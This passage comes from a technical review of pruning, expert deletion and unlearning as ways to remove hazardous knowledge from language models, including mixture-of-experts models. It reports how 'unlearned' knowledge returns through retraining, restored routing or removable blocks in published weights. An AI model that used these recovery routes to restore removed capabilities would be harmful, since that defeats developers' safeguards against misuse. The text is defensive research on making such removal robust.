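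Other studies also find relatively clear structure in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its experts received the highest description scores among the three models Herbst and colleagues examined. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the experts richest in a domain's units received a share of the routing 26 percentage points higher for that domain than for others. The difference was under 4 points in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

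However, Salomone and colleagues checked only routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They did not remove its language and task families and apply the one-third rule, so it is unknown whether the clearer routing would lead to cleaner deletions. That ablation would also show whether their test can detect several modules in a model that has them.

Even if languages do separate more easily, this is only modestly encouraging for removing hazardous knowledge. Bandarkar and colleagues' results suggest that language experts mostly convert text into and out of a representation that the languages share. A model that lost its Arabic experts could probably still answer a virology question in English. Virology has no script of its own, so separating it from medicine is probably more like separating maths from general reasoning than separating Arabic from English.

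## Pruning neurons and experts to keep or remove a skill

Salomone and colleagues deleted experts to see what Command A+ could no longer do. Most pruning research instead aims to make a smaller model that still does one job well, by keeping the parts that matter for that job and deleting the rest. Researchers may report finding a model's "maths experts" in either kind of study, but the two kinds test different claims, and success at keeping a skill is poor evidence that a developer could remove it.

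### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

A set of experts is sufficient for a skill if the model keeps the skill when all other experts are removed, and necessary if the model loses the skill when the set is removed. Removing a set is the same as keeping only the experts outside it, so a set is necessary exactly when the remaining experts are not sufficient.

Suppose experts A and B store the same facts about viruses, and expert C turns questions into a form that either of them can use. A and C are enough to answer virology questions, so someone who kept only those two would see good answers and might call A the virology expert. But deleting only A would not remove the skill, because B has the same facts, and deleting C would remove virology along with every other skill that uses C. To remove only virology, a developer has to delete both A and B. Pruning for efficiency tends to hide the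 need to delete both, because a good method discards B as a duplicate.

### Deleting the units that favour one skill

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, pruned ordinary language models, which have no experts, in order to remove a skill. They scored each unit $n$ by comparing its activity on a forget set and a retain set:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}, \qquad I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|,$$

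where $z_n(d)$ is the unit's activity on token $d$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. A unit that averages 2.0 and 1.0 scores only 2, even though it is more active on code. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of units with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model and repeated this, because other units can take over the work of those that are lost.

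Pruning a model with 6.7 billion parameters from Meta's OPT family could reduce its accuracy at predicting code by about 35% while reducing its accuracy on general text by about 5%. When pruning reduced accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. The first units removed were therefore fairly selective for code, and deeper pruning did more damage to general text prediction. Python was harder to separate from programming in general than programming was from ordinary text.

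The result also depended on the model. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned a smaller OPT model, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points for feed-forward units and 28.4 for attention units. In a Pythia model of similar size, the gap was about 46 points for both. OPT's developers used dropout and Pythia's did not, so Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes units more specialised. This surprised them because they had expected dropout to create redundancy. The explanation is only a guess, since the two families differ in other ways, including their activation functions.

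Pochinkov and Schoots measured how well the models predicted the next token of code, which is weaker evidence than a programming test. In Command A+, removing the code experts raised the error on programming text without changing how many problems the model solved. Pochinkov and Schoots also left out a relearning test because of the resources it would have required.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied a similar score to a vision model that sorts images into 100 classes, which belong to 20 broader groups such as fish or reptiles. For each group, they deleted units until accuracy on it had fallen by a target amount. This also lowered accuracy on related groups, such as the cluster of fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles. Deleting the units for group A could lower accuracy on group B more than deleting B's units lowered accuracy on A.

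Overlapping sets of units would produce this asymmetry. If fish depended on ten units, and reptiles on the same ten plus twenty more, then deleting the reptile units would remove all the fish units, while deleting the fish units would remove only a third of the reptile units. The same could happen with hazardous virology and general biology, so a developer would need to test how deleting the virology units affects general biology.

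Selectivity fell considerably when the target was an 80% drop instead of 50%. Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the attention layers, which they did not prune, still carried a strong signal about the image. If so, a large drop would require deleting many feed-forward units that do other work.

They repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B, a language model, with a target of a 20% drop. Deleting the units selected for biomedical papers also lowered the model's scores on exam questions in professional medicine, genetics, anatomy and college chemistry. Some side effects were harder to explain. Deleting the units selected for philosophy papers damaged predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than deleting the units selected for those proceedings did.

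In a control network with random weights, the units selected for different groups overlapped in much the same pattern as in the trained network, although the amounts differed. Part of the overlap must therefore come from similarity between the inputs, not from any learned skill.

### Why a narrow model may need broad training

If developers could train a model on only the skills they want, they would not have to delete the others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task on which such training fails. The input contains 64 bits and four switches. Each switch is assigned four of the bits, and when it is on, the network must report whether the number of ones among them is odd. When all four switches are on, the network must report whether the total number of ones across all 16 assigned bits is odd.

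Of 40 networks trained on the four simple tasks together with the combined one, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. None of the 40 trained on the combined task alone did. This is probably because the first group could solve the simple tasks in one layer and combine the four answers in the next, while the second group had to discover a rule about 16 positions directly. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and note that some systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need training on a broad body of text.

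If skills build on each other in this way, a narrow model may have to start as a broad one and lose its other skills afterwards. Deleting the units for a simple task should then damage the combined task as well, while deleting only the step that combines the answers could leave the simple tasks intact.

Michaud and colleagues then trained networks on two separate families of such tasks and tried to keep one family's combined task while removing the other's. They ranked each unit by how much removing it changed the error on the wanted task, and deleted the least important units first. After they had pruned as far as they could while keeping the wanted task, a short period of further training often brought back part of the unwanted task too. The units sufficient for one task still held some of the other. The random starting weights strongly affected how entangled the two tasks were.

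Training with a penalty before pruning helped. The penalty, called the group lasso, is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one unit. If two units each have weights with a squared sum of 1, the penalty is 2. If one unit carries the same total and the other has only zeros, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Further training on the wanted task under this penalty therefore concentrates the task in fewer units and shrinks weights that it does not need. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could prune more units, and they could no longer recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. The extra training had itself erased the task, so this success does not show that the original network contained a removable part for it.

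Michaud and colleagues had less success with a language model. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to keep its ability to predict Python code, then trained it briefly on Python to repair the damage. Deleting the units with the least estimated effect on Python worked no better than deleting units at random. This suggests that the model had no clear set of Python units, but the estimate measured only effects on Python. A unit that matters for all text would rank highly, whereas the ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots used would mark it as unselective. The retraining may also have hidden differences between the two sets of deleted units. Michaud and colleagues did not test which other skills the pruned model had lost.

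### Keeping the experts for one task

Pruning has been more successful at finding small sets of experts that are sufficient for a task. *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the common finding that a model can lose a large fraction of its experts with little harm, provided the remaining ones suit the work it has to do.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, introduced a widely used method, EASY-EP. It runs the model on about 25 example problems, together with the model's own answers, and scores expert $i$ by

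$$I(E_i) = \sum_t g_{i,t}\, \|e_{i,t}\|\, \big(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde h_t)\big).$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is the router's weight for the expert on token $t$, and $\|e_{i,t}\|$ is the size of the expert's output. The last factor is one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the routed experts add their output, so tokens whose state changes direction more count for more. For example, a token with a router weight of 0.5, an output of size 2 and a cosine of 0.9 contributes $0.5 \times 2 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.1$.

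Dong and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. The full model solved 77.1% of the problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition. With only the half of its experts that EASY-EP ranked highest, it solved 79.2%. Keeping the half that the router used most often gave only 19.3%, and keeping a random half gave 8.3%. As in Engmann and colleagues' ablations, frequency of use was a poor guide to importance.

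Dong and colleagues also deleted experts that seemed specific to one subject. These were the experts among the 128 with the most router weight for that subject but not among the top 128 for either of the other two. The same model therefore underwent both tests. The table gives its scores in percent:

| Experts | Maths (AIME) | Science (GPQA) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
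| Only the maths half kept | 79.2 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Only the science half kept | 64.6 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Only the code half kept | 38.0 | 39.9 | 61.1 |
| Maths-only experts deleted | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science-only experts deleted | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Code-only experts deleted | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Half the experts were sufficient for each subject. The deletions were also selective, lowering the other subjects' scores by at most a fifth as much as the intended subject's. But they removed very little of each skill. The model kept 87% of its maths score without its maths-only experts, and it kept 83% in science and 88% in code after the corresponding deletions. Most of each score evidently depended on experts that the subjects share, or on other experts that can replace the missing ones. The comparison also lacks a control that deletes the same number of random experts.

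Keeping only one subject's experts also did not reliably remove skills in other subjects. The model that kept only the half chosen for maths still correctly answered 46% of questions from a medical licensing exam, compared with 93% for the full model, although its score on tasks that involve using a computer fell from 40.5% to 3.5%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the pruned models keep a core of reasoning experts. A company that released a "maths-only" model made this way could not assume that the model had lost its medical knowledge.

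Other studies confirm that which experts to keep depends on the task. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), researchers removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used maths text to choose which experts to keep, the model scored 89.8% on school maths problems, against 89.1% for the full model. When they chose experts for code, it scored 89.6% on programming problems, against 93.3%. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes similar work on translation by Martin and colleagues, who could delete half of a model's experts with negligible loss, or three quarters if they then briefly trained all the remaining weights.

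Such a set may be nearly useless for another purpose. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares the 128 experts out of 256 that rank highest for code with the 128 that rank highest for encyclopedia text. Together the two sets contain 198 experts, so they share 58. Two random halves would share 64 on average, so an expert's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues kept a single set of units for all domains. With half the units removed, six models retained between 44% and 88% of their original performance.

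Even the form of the example text matters. When Dong and colleagues used general web text to choose which of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep, the pruned model solved none of the maths or programming problems. Using maths text of the kind found in pretraining data raised the maths score to only 29%. The experts needed for reading about a subject apparently differ from those needed for solving its problems, which fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice questions and free-form answers rely on different units.

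Low scores after pruning can also mislead in the other direction. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, compared ways of choosing which experts to delete from Mixtral. One of the best was to delete those with the least total activity. Deleting half the experts in one step cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 60% to 19%. Deleting them in rounds and recalculating the experts' scores each time cut it only to 36%. With some training on general text between rounds, it fell only to 41%.

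A score of 19% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain it. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that pruning mainly damages the ability to follow instructions. They found that models pruned in rounds recovered much of their lost performance when the prompt included a few worked examples. Such examples do not change any weights, so the knowledge behind the recovered answers must have survived the pruning. Someone who tested such a model only on questions without worked examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had lost the knowledge.

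### Training experts to work in groups

Many models cannot keep a skill with far fewer than half of their experts. When cut to a quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 still did well at maths but scored only 27% on the medical exam. In EMO, released in May 2026, Wang and colleagues instead trained a model from the start so that small groups of experts could work without the rest.

In a standard model, each token chooses its experts independently. EMO first chooses a pool of experts for a whole document, by averaging the router's weights over all its tokens and taking the $d$ experts with the highest averages. Each token must then choose its experts from the pool. Suppose a document has two tokens, a layer has four experts, and the router's weights are:

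| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.075 |

With a pool of two, the document gets experts 1 and 3. If each token uses two experts, the first token would normally go to experts 1 and 2, but in EMO it goes to experts 1 and 3, with weights rescaled to 0.77 and 0.23. Because a document usually has one subject, this encourages experts that serve the same subject to form groups, without anyone having to label the subjects.

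The usual penalty for uneven use of experts makes it harder to keep each document within its pool of experts when the training system applies the penalty to only a few documents at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated it over a much larger collection of documents, so that different documents could use different pools. They also varied the pool size at random. Models trained with a fixed pool size worked well only when the number of experts kept matched that size.

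EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time, and was trained on a trillion tokens. The complete model performed about as well as a standard one with the same architecture and data, scoring 42.8% on MMLU against 42.4%, though it was slightly worse on most other tests. When the researchers kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost 10. When they kept 12.5%, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave the standard model at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

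The standard model's experts grouped tokens into clusters for prepositions and proper names, while EMO's had clusters for health, politics and film reviews. One example was often enough to find a good set of EMO's experts for a subject.

Applying the restriction only late in training produced a weaker version of the same effect. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had already seen a trillion tokens and trained it with document pools for another 50 billion. The MMLU scores, in percent, were:

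| Experts kept | Pools throughout training | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The exception was MMLU's catch-all category, "other", on which small sets of EMO's experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it does not represent a specific subject. They see the failure as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, which is reasonable, since a mixed collection of questions should need experts from many groups.

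All these results are about whether a set of experts is sufficient for a subject. Wang and colleagues did not delete the experts for one subject and test what the other experts could still do. They suggest this as future work and mention biomedical knowledge as something a developer might make available only under certain conditions. If 32 experts are sufficient for biology, the other 96 might be sufficient too. Small random sets performed close to chance, so the knowledge is not duplicated everywhere, but a set of 96 is much larger and could still contain enough of it.

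### Many very small experts

Another approach is to make experts so small that each has room for only one concept. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, trained models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so each expert combines two reusable halves. In one version of the design, expert $(i, j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, \sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,$$

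where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A layer stores 512 first halves ($U_i$, $b_i$) and 512 second halves ($V_j$, $c_j$), which make $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ pairs.

Some of these experts distinguish meanings and not just word forms. One responded to "Bay" in phrases such as "Bay Area", and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". The model averaged 47.8% on eight tests, slightly below the 48.4% of an ordinary model of similar size.

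Unlike EMO's developers, Park and colleagues directly tested whether a subject's experts are necessary for it. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router's probability of choosing that expert was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. On average, each of the 14 subjects was assigned about 2.2% of the experts. They then deleted one subject's experts at a time and measured accuracy on all 14 subjects in MMLU.

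The deletions mostly affected the intended subject, but the drops in accuracy were small, from 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points and 2.7 on average. Monet models of this size score about 35% on MMLU, only ten points above guessing, so a typical deletion removed roughly a quarter of that margin.

The side effects were largely in neighbouring subjects. Deleting the biology experts lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in biology and 1.9 in health. Deleting the health experts lowered accuracy by 3.2 points in health but raised it slightly in biology. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in chemistry and 2.4 in biology. The asymmetry between biology and health resembles the one between related groups of images, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove hazardous biology and keep medicine.

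Park and colleagues found broader damage when they tried to remove subjects from other models, including OLMoE and an ordinary network with the LLaMA architecture. But the comparison is uneven. They suppressed about 6% of the ordinary network's units per subject, nearly three times the share of experts they deleted from Monet. No expert in OLMoE met their standard for specialisation, so they had to use a different rule.

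Programming languages separated much more clearly. A version of Monet trained on code lost the following amounts, in percentage points, on a test that counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeds:

| Experts deleted | Loss in that language | Average loss in the other five | Worst loss in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.6 | 1.1 | 2.9 (Lua) |
| C++ | 15.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 (Python) |
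| Java | 20.4 | 1.8 | 5.3 (Python) |
| JavaScript | 9.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 (PHP) |
| Lua | 15.7 | 0.6 | 2.5 (PHP) |
| PHP | 26.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 (Python) |

The test is lenient, which makes the large losses more convincing. Five of the six deletions would also meet the one-third limit on side effects that Salomone and colleagues set for Command A+, and the JavaScript deletion slightly exceeds it, at 3.1/9.1 = 0.34. Pochinkov and Schoots found Python difficult to separate from other code in ordinary networks, so Monet's design probably helps. But a programming language, like Arabic, has its own vocabulary and syntax, so the model may have lost the ability to write Python while keeping the algorithms it would express in it. Those algorithms are closer to what a developer would want to remove from a model that can write malicious software.

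Park and colleagues also deleted experts whose use correlated with toxic text. They measured the probability that the model would produce at least one toxic continuation when given a toxic prompt repeatedly. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered this probability from 93% to 77%, with no change in average performance on other tests. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56%, and average performance fell by about one point.

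Each expert in Monet combines a first half and a second half. Each half belongs to 512 experts, so a developer cannot erase one expert's weights without damaging many others. Deleting an expert instead means blocking that combination, which leaves both halves in the model. If the developer published the weights, anyone could remove the block.

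## Unlearning by changing the weights of a trained model

Unlearning makes small changes to many individual weights, whereas pruning removes whole units or experts. In principle, unlearning could therefore remove a capability from parts of the network that also support other capabilities. In practice, most methods lower the model's score on the unwanted subject but leave much of the knowledge in the weights. Mixture-of-experts models complicate unlearning further, because their routers can learn to send inputs away from the experts that hold the knowledge.

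### Forgetting and retaining at once

Most unlearning methods continue the training of a finished model with a loss that has two terms:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The first term rewards forgetting on the forget set $D_f$, the second rewards unchanged behaviour on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The simplest forget term reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. This method is called gradient ascent, or gradient difference when combined with a retain term. The reversed loss has no minimum. Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it by as much as lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.01, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

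Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, has a fixed target instead. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes the hidden states of forget text towards a random vector and holds those of retain text where they were:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \| h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \|^2.$$

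Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $c$ sets the length of the target. If a layer had two units, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, every token of hazardous text would have the target $(6, 8)$. Later layers would then receive nearly the same state for smallpox as for influenza, so they could not distinguish the two.

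In an early version of the method, called CUT, Li and colleagues took the direction from the difference between the model's states when prompts called it a novice and when they called it an expert. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But that average covers 57 subjects, and scores dropped greatly in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, though college biology held steady. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore adds a third set of test data, on subjects adjacent to the forgotten one.

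CUT also changed the weights of only three layers. Any knowledge of viruses that the other layers held was still there afterwards.

### Suppression and erasure

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues examined a published RMU model whose WMDP biology score had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9%. A little further training on text that did not contain the answers brought the score back above 60%. They also recovered the original score without changing any weights, so the knowledge must have survived.

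Łucki and colleagues trained the same model to refuse hazardous questions. It scored 27.9%, slightly lower than the RMU model, so a low score doesn't show whether a model has forgotten the answers or is refusing to give them. Trying to read the answers directly from the intermediate layers gave 48.2% for the refusing model and 31.8% for the RMU model. Li and colleagues had also found that linear decoders could recover almost nothing after CUT, and had taken this as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' results show that this inference is unreliable. RMU scrambles the model's hidden states on hazardous text, which leaves a decoder little to read, but the weights that would process an unscrambled state may be intact. Much of RMU's effect depended on only 0.9% of the weights. The method seems to have added a small removable part that blocks the knowledge,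 which is nearly the opposite of deleting a module.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formally describes how a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. It divides a model into a backbone, which produces hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into text. If the decoder becomes insensitive to some information, the output reveals almost nothing about it, but the amount left in the hidden states depends only on the backbone. Changing the decoder can therefore be enough to minimize a loss computed only from outputs. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, the weakest of its three levels of unlearning.

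Suppression also varies between models unlearned with the same method. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge remained inside unlearned models, and found that within each method, higher access predicted greater recovery. Access depended on the training settings and on which saved copy of the model the researchers chose, so one good result for a method is weak evidence about how well it will work on the next model.

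### Routers that turn to other experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the forget loss can fall without any change to the experts that hold the knowledge, because the router can send the text to other experts. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found this after standard unlearning methods damaged two such models unusually badly. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 routed experts per layer and uses 6 for each token. In each layer, 6 to 9 experts processed most of the tokens in the WMDP forget set, and the router selected fewer and fewer of these experts as unlearning went on.

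When unlearning causes the routers to send hazardous text to different experts, it stops changing the original experts, so their knowledge stays. The forget loss instead damages the replacement experts, although they never held that knowledge. Freezing the routers does not solve the problem, because a router's choice depends on the hidden state it receives, and changes to experts in earlier layers alter that state.

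SEUF, the remedy that Zhuang and colleagues propose, first ranks experts by their average router weight on the forget set. It then updates only the top expert, along with the part of the router that scores it, which together make up 0.06% of the model's parameters. An extra penalty anchors the router to this expert:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \| g - a \|^2,$$

where $g$ lists the router's weights and $a$ is 1 for the target expert and 0 for the others. With three experts and the first as target, router weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a penalty of $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$. If the router turns away, to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty rises to 1.26.

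The table gives scores in percent. A good method brings WMDP close to 25% and leaves MMLU unchanged.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent with SEUF | 29.9 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 51.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
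| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

SEUF clearly prevents much of the collateral damage, but it is less clear whether it does so by finding the right expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU lowered the WMDP score far less when applied to a random expert than to the chosen one. But in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a random expert produced slightly more forgetting and lowered the MMLU score by only 2.4 more points.

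Changing one expert in one layer also probably can't erase knowledge that six or more experts in every layer seem to handle. The changed expert may instead disrupt the states that the others need. The side effects grew when Zhuang and colleagues changed more experts. At about the same level of forgetting with gradient ascent, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51.0% on MMLU with one expert changed, 46.5% with six in the same layer and 25.7% with six spread over different layers. Adversarial prompts failed to recover the forgotten answers from a SEUF model, but this is a weaker test than retraining.

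### Holding the routing in place

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, tested whether knowledge survives in the experts that the router no longer selects by making unlearned models use the experts that the original router would have selected. This raised the WMDP score from 26% to 37% for models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, from 25% to 33% for SEUF, and from 24% to 27% for their own method, GRIP. They report recovery rates of 11%, 8% and 3%, but these are percentage points of all the questions, so the share of lost answers that came back must be higher.

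GRIP restricts changes to the weights the router uses to score each expert. For expert $j$, it allows a change $\delta$ only if $\delta \cdot x = 0$ for every retain state $x$ that uses the expert. For other retain states, the expert's score may rise, but not enough for the router to select it. The expert's own weights can change freely. Applying these conditions to all retain text at every step would take too much computation, so the researchers enforce them on small batches.

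Suppose expert $j$ handles a retain state $(1, 0)$ and a forget state $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the proposed unlearning update is $\delta = (-1, -1)$. This update would lower the expert's score by 1 on the retain text and 1.4 on the forget text. GRIP removes the component along the retain state, leaving $(0, -1)$. The retain score no longer changes, but the forget score still falls by 0.8, so the router might still route hazardous text away from the expert. If the forget state were $(0.98, 0.2)$, much closer to the retain state, its score would fall by only 0.2. GRIP therefore blocks the shortcut best when the router receives similar states for the two kinds of text.

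To measure how well routing survives, Zhu and colleagues divide the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning by the number chosen at either time. For a model with eight active experts, keeping six of them gives $6/10 = 0.6$. They average this routing stability over retain text. For RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the results were:

| Router | WMDP | Retain accuracy | Routing stability |
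|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
| SEUF | 25% | 58% | 0.89 |
| GRIP during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| GRIP as a correction afterwards | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

With gradient difference, stability was only 0.21 without any restriction, which corresponds to keeping about three experts in eight. GRIP raised it to at least 0.94. Applying GRIP during training takes 1.71 times as long as ordinary unlearning, and applying it afterward as a correction takes 1.21 times as long.

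High routing stability on retain text explains why the model keeps its other skills. The test with the original routing is better evidence of forgetting, because stability on retain text does not show that hazardous text still reaches its original experts. That test suggests GRIP leaves little hazardous knowledge in the experts. But they may have learned to suppress the knowledge, as ordinary networks do, and finding out would require further training.

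Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, identify another cause of damage. Retain text protects an expert only if the router sends some of it there. Under gradient difference, the gradient for expert $j$ is

$$-\,p_j^f\, \bar g_j^f + \lambda\, p_j^r\, \bar g_j^r,$$

where $p_j^f$ and $p_j^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert and $\bar g_j^f$ and $\bar g_j^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert receives 40% of forget tokens but only 2% of retain tokens. With average gradients of equal size and $\lambda = 1$, forgetting outweighs retaining by 20 to 1. Setting $\lambda = 20$ would balance this expert, but for another that receives 10% of both, retaining would now outweigh forgetting by 20 to 1.

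Their method, TRACE, updates only the experts that process an unusually large share of the forget tokens. It also gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach these experts. The WMDP scores below are percentages averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference | 25.6 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
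| SEUF | 26.1 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
| TRACE, selection only | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| TRACE, complete | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

Most of the improvement came from updating several chosen experts and leaving the rest unchanged. Reweighting the retain text added about one point on MMLU in the first model and two in the second. Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as retain text. When they ran plain gradient difference with retain text about biology and computing instead, it did about as well as TRACE, so part of the damage in earlier experiments probably came from retain text that was never routed to the relevant experts. They report overall MMLU scores, which could hide a loss in virology like the one Li and colleagues found.

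### Forgetting France's capital, and Italy's with it

Unlearning can also spread to related facts in models without experts. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes an experiment that made a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This also unlearned the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. "Paris" can become less likely because the model loses the fact, but also because it loses the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that a noun will follow "is". The experiment did not affect the false statement that Italy's capital is Paris, and the effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets. The researchers suspect that the model mostly forgot how to understand the English word "capital" in this context.

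Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, obtained 84% for the capital of Spain. Their figure is the cosine similarity between the weight changes that unlearning each fact would cause, so it describes the direction of a single step and not the share of questions a finished model gets wrong. The reason for the overlap lies in how training changes a weight matrix. For one token, the change is the product of the activity $a$ coming into the matrix and the gradient $g$ coming back from the output. For two facts, the similarity of the changes is therefore

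$$\cos(g\,a^\top,\, g'a'^\top) = \cos(g, g')\,\cos(a, a').$$

Similarities of 0.88 between the gradients and 0.95 between the activities would give about 0.84. Two sentences about capitals share most of their activity, and only a small part of it is specific to France.

The same overlap may explain why forgotten knowledge returns. If unlearning suppresses a hazardous fact by damaging the model's general concept of a virus, any later training on biology would tend to repair that concept and restore the fact with it. This would explain Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining a model on some removed facts restores others that do not follow from them.

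One remedy is to block every change that would harm performance on the retain set. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, call this disruption masking. For each weight, they compute one gradient for unlearning and one for the retain set, and they apply the unlearning gradient only if the two have the same sign.

If three weights have unlearning gradients of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 and retain gradients of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, a small step of size $\eta$ against the unlearning gradient changes the retain loss by $-\eta(0.03 - 0.18 + 0.10)$, a rise of $0.05\eta$. Masking drops the second weight, whose gradients have opposite signs, from the update, and the retain loss then falls by $0.13\eta$. Combined with other changes, masking improved on TAR, the best earlier method tested, by 40% after relearning. The models were small, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters,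 and one of the researchers called the remaining drop in WMDP accuracy "underwhelming" in a discussion of the progress report.

In the same project, the researchers ablated units that were active on forget text and inactive on retain text, but the capability returned after further training. Ablating individual weights worked better, which they attributed to its finer granularity.

### Changing the directions that other text does not use

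Sondej and Yang attribute the failure of coarse ablations to superposition, so they look for directions instead of units. After each pass through the forget text, they find the directions in which activations and gradients vary most, which tend to carry common content. They remove these directions from the activations and gradients before each update in the next pass, so the update acts only on what is left. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced WMDP accuracy after relearning over 30 times as much as the best competing method did.

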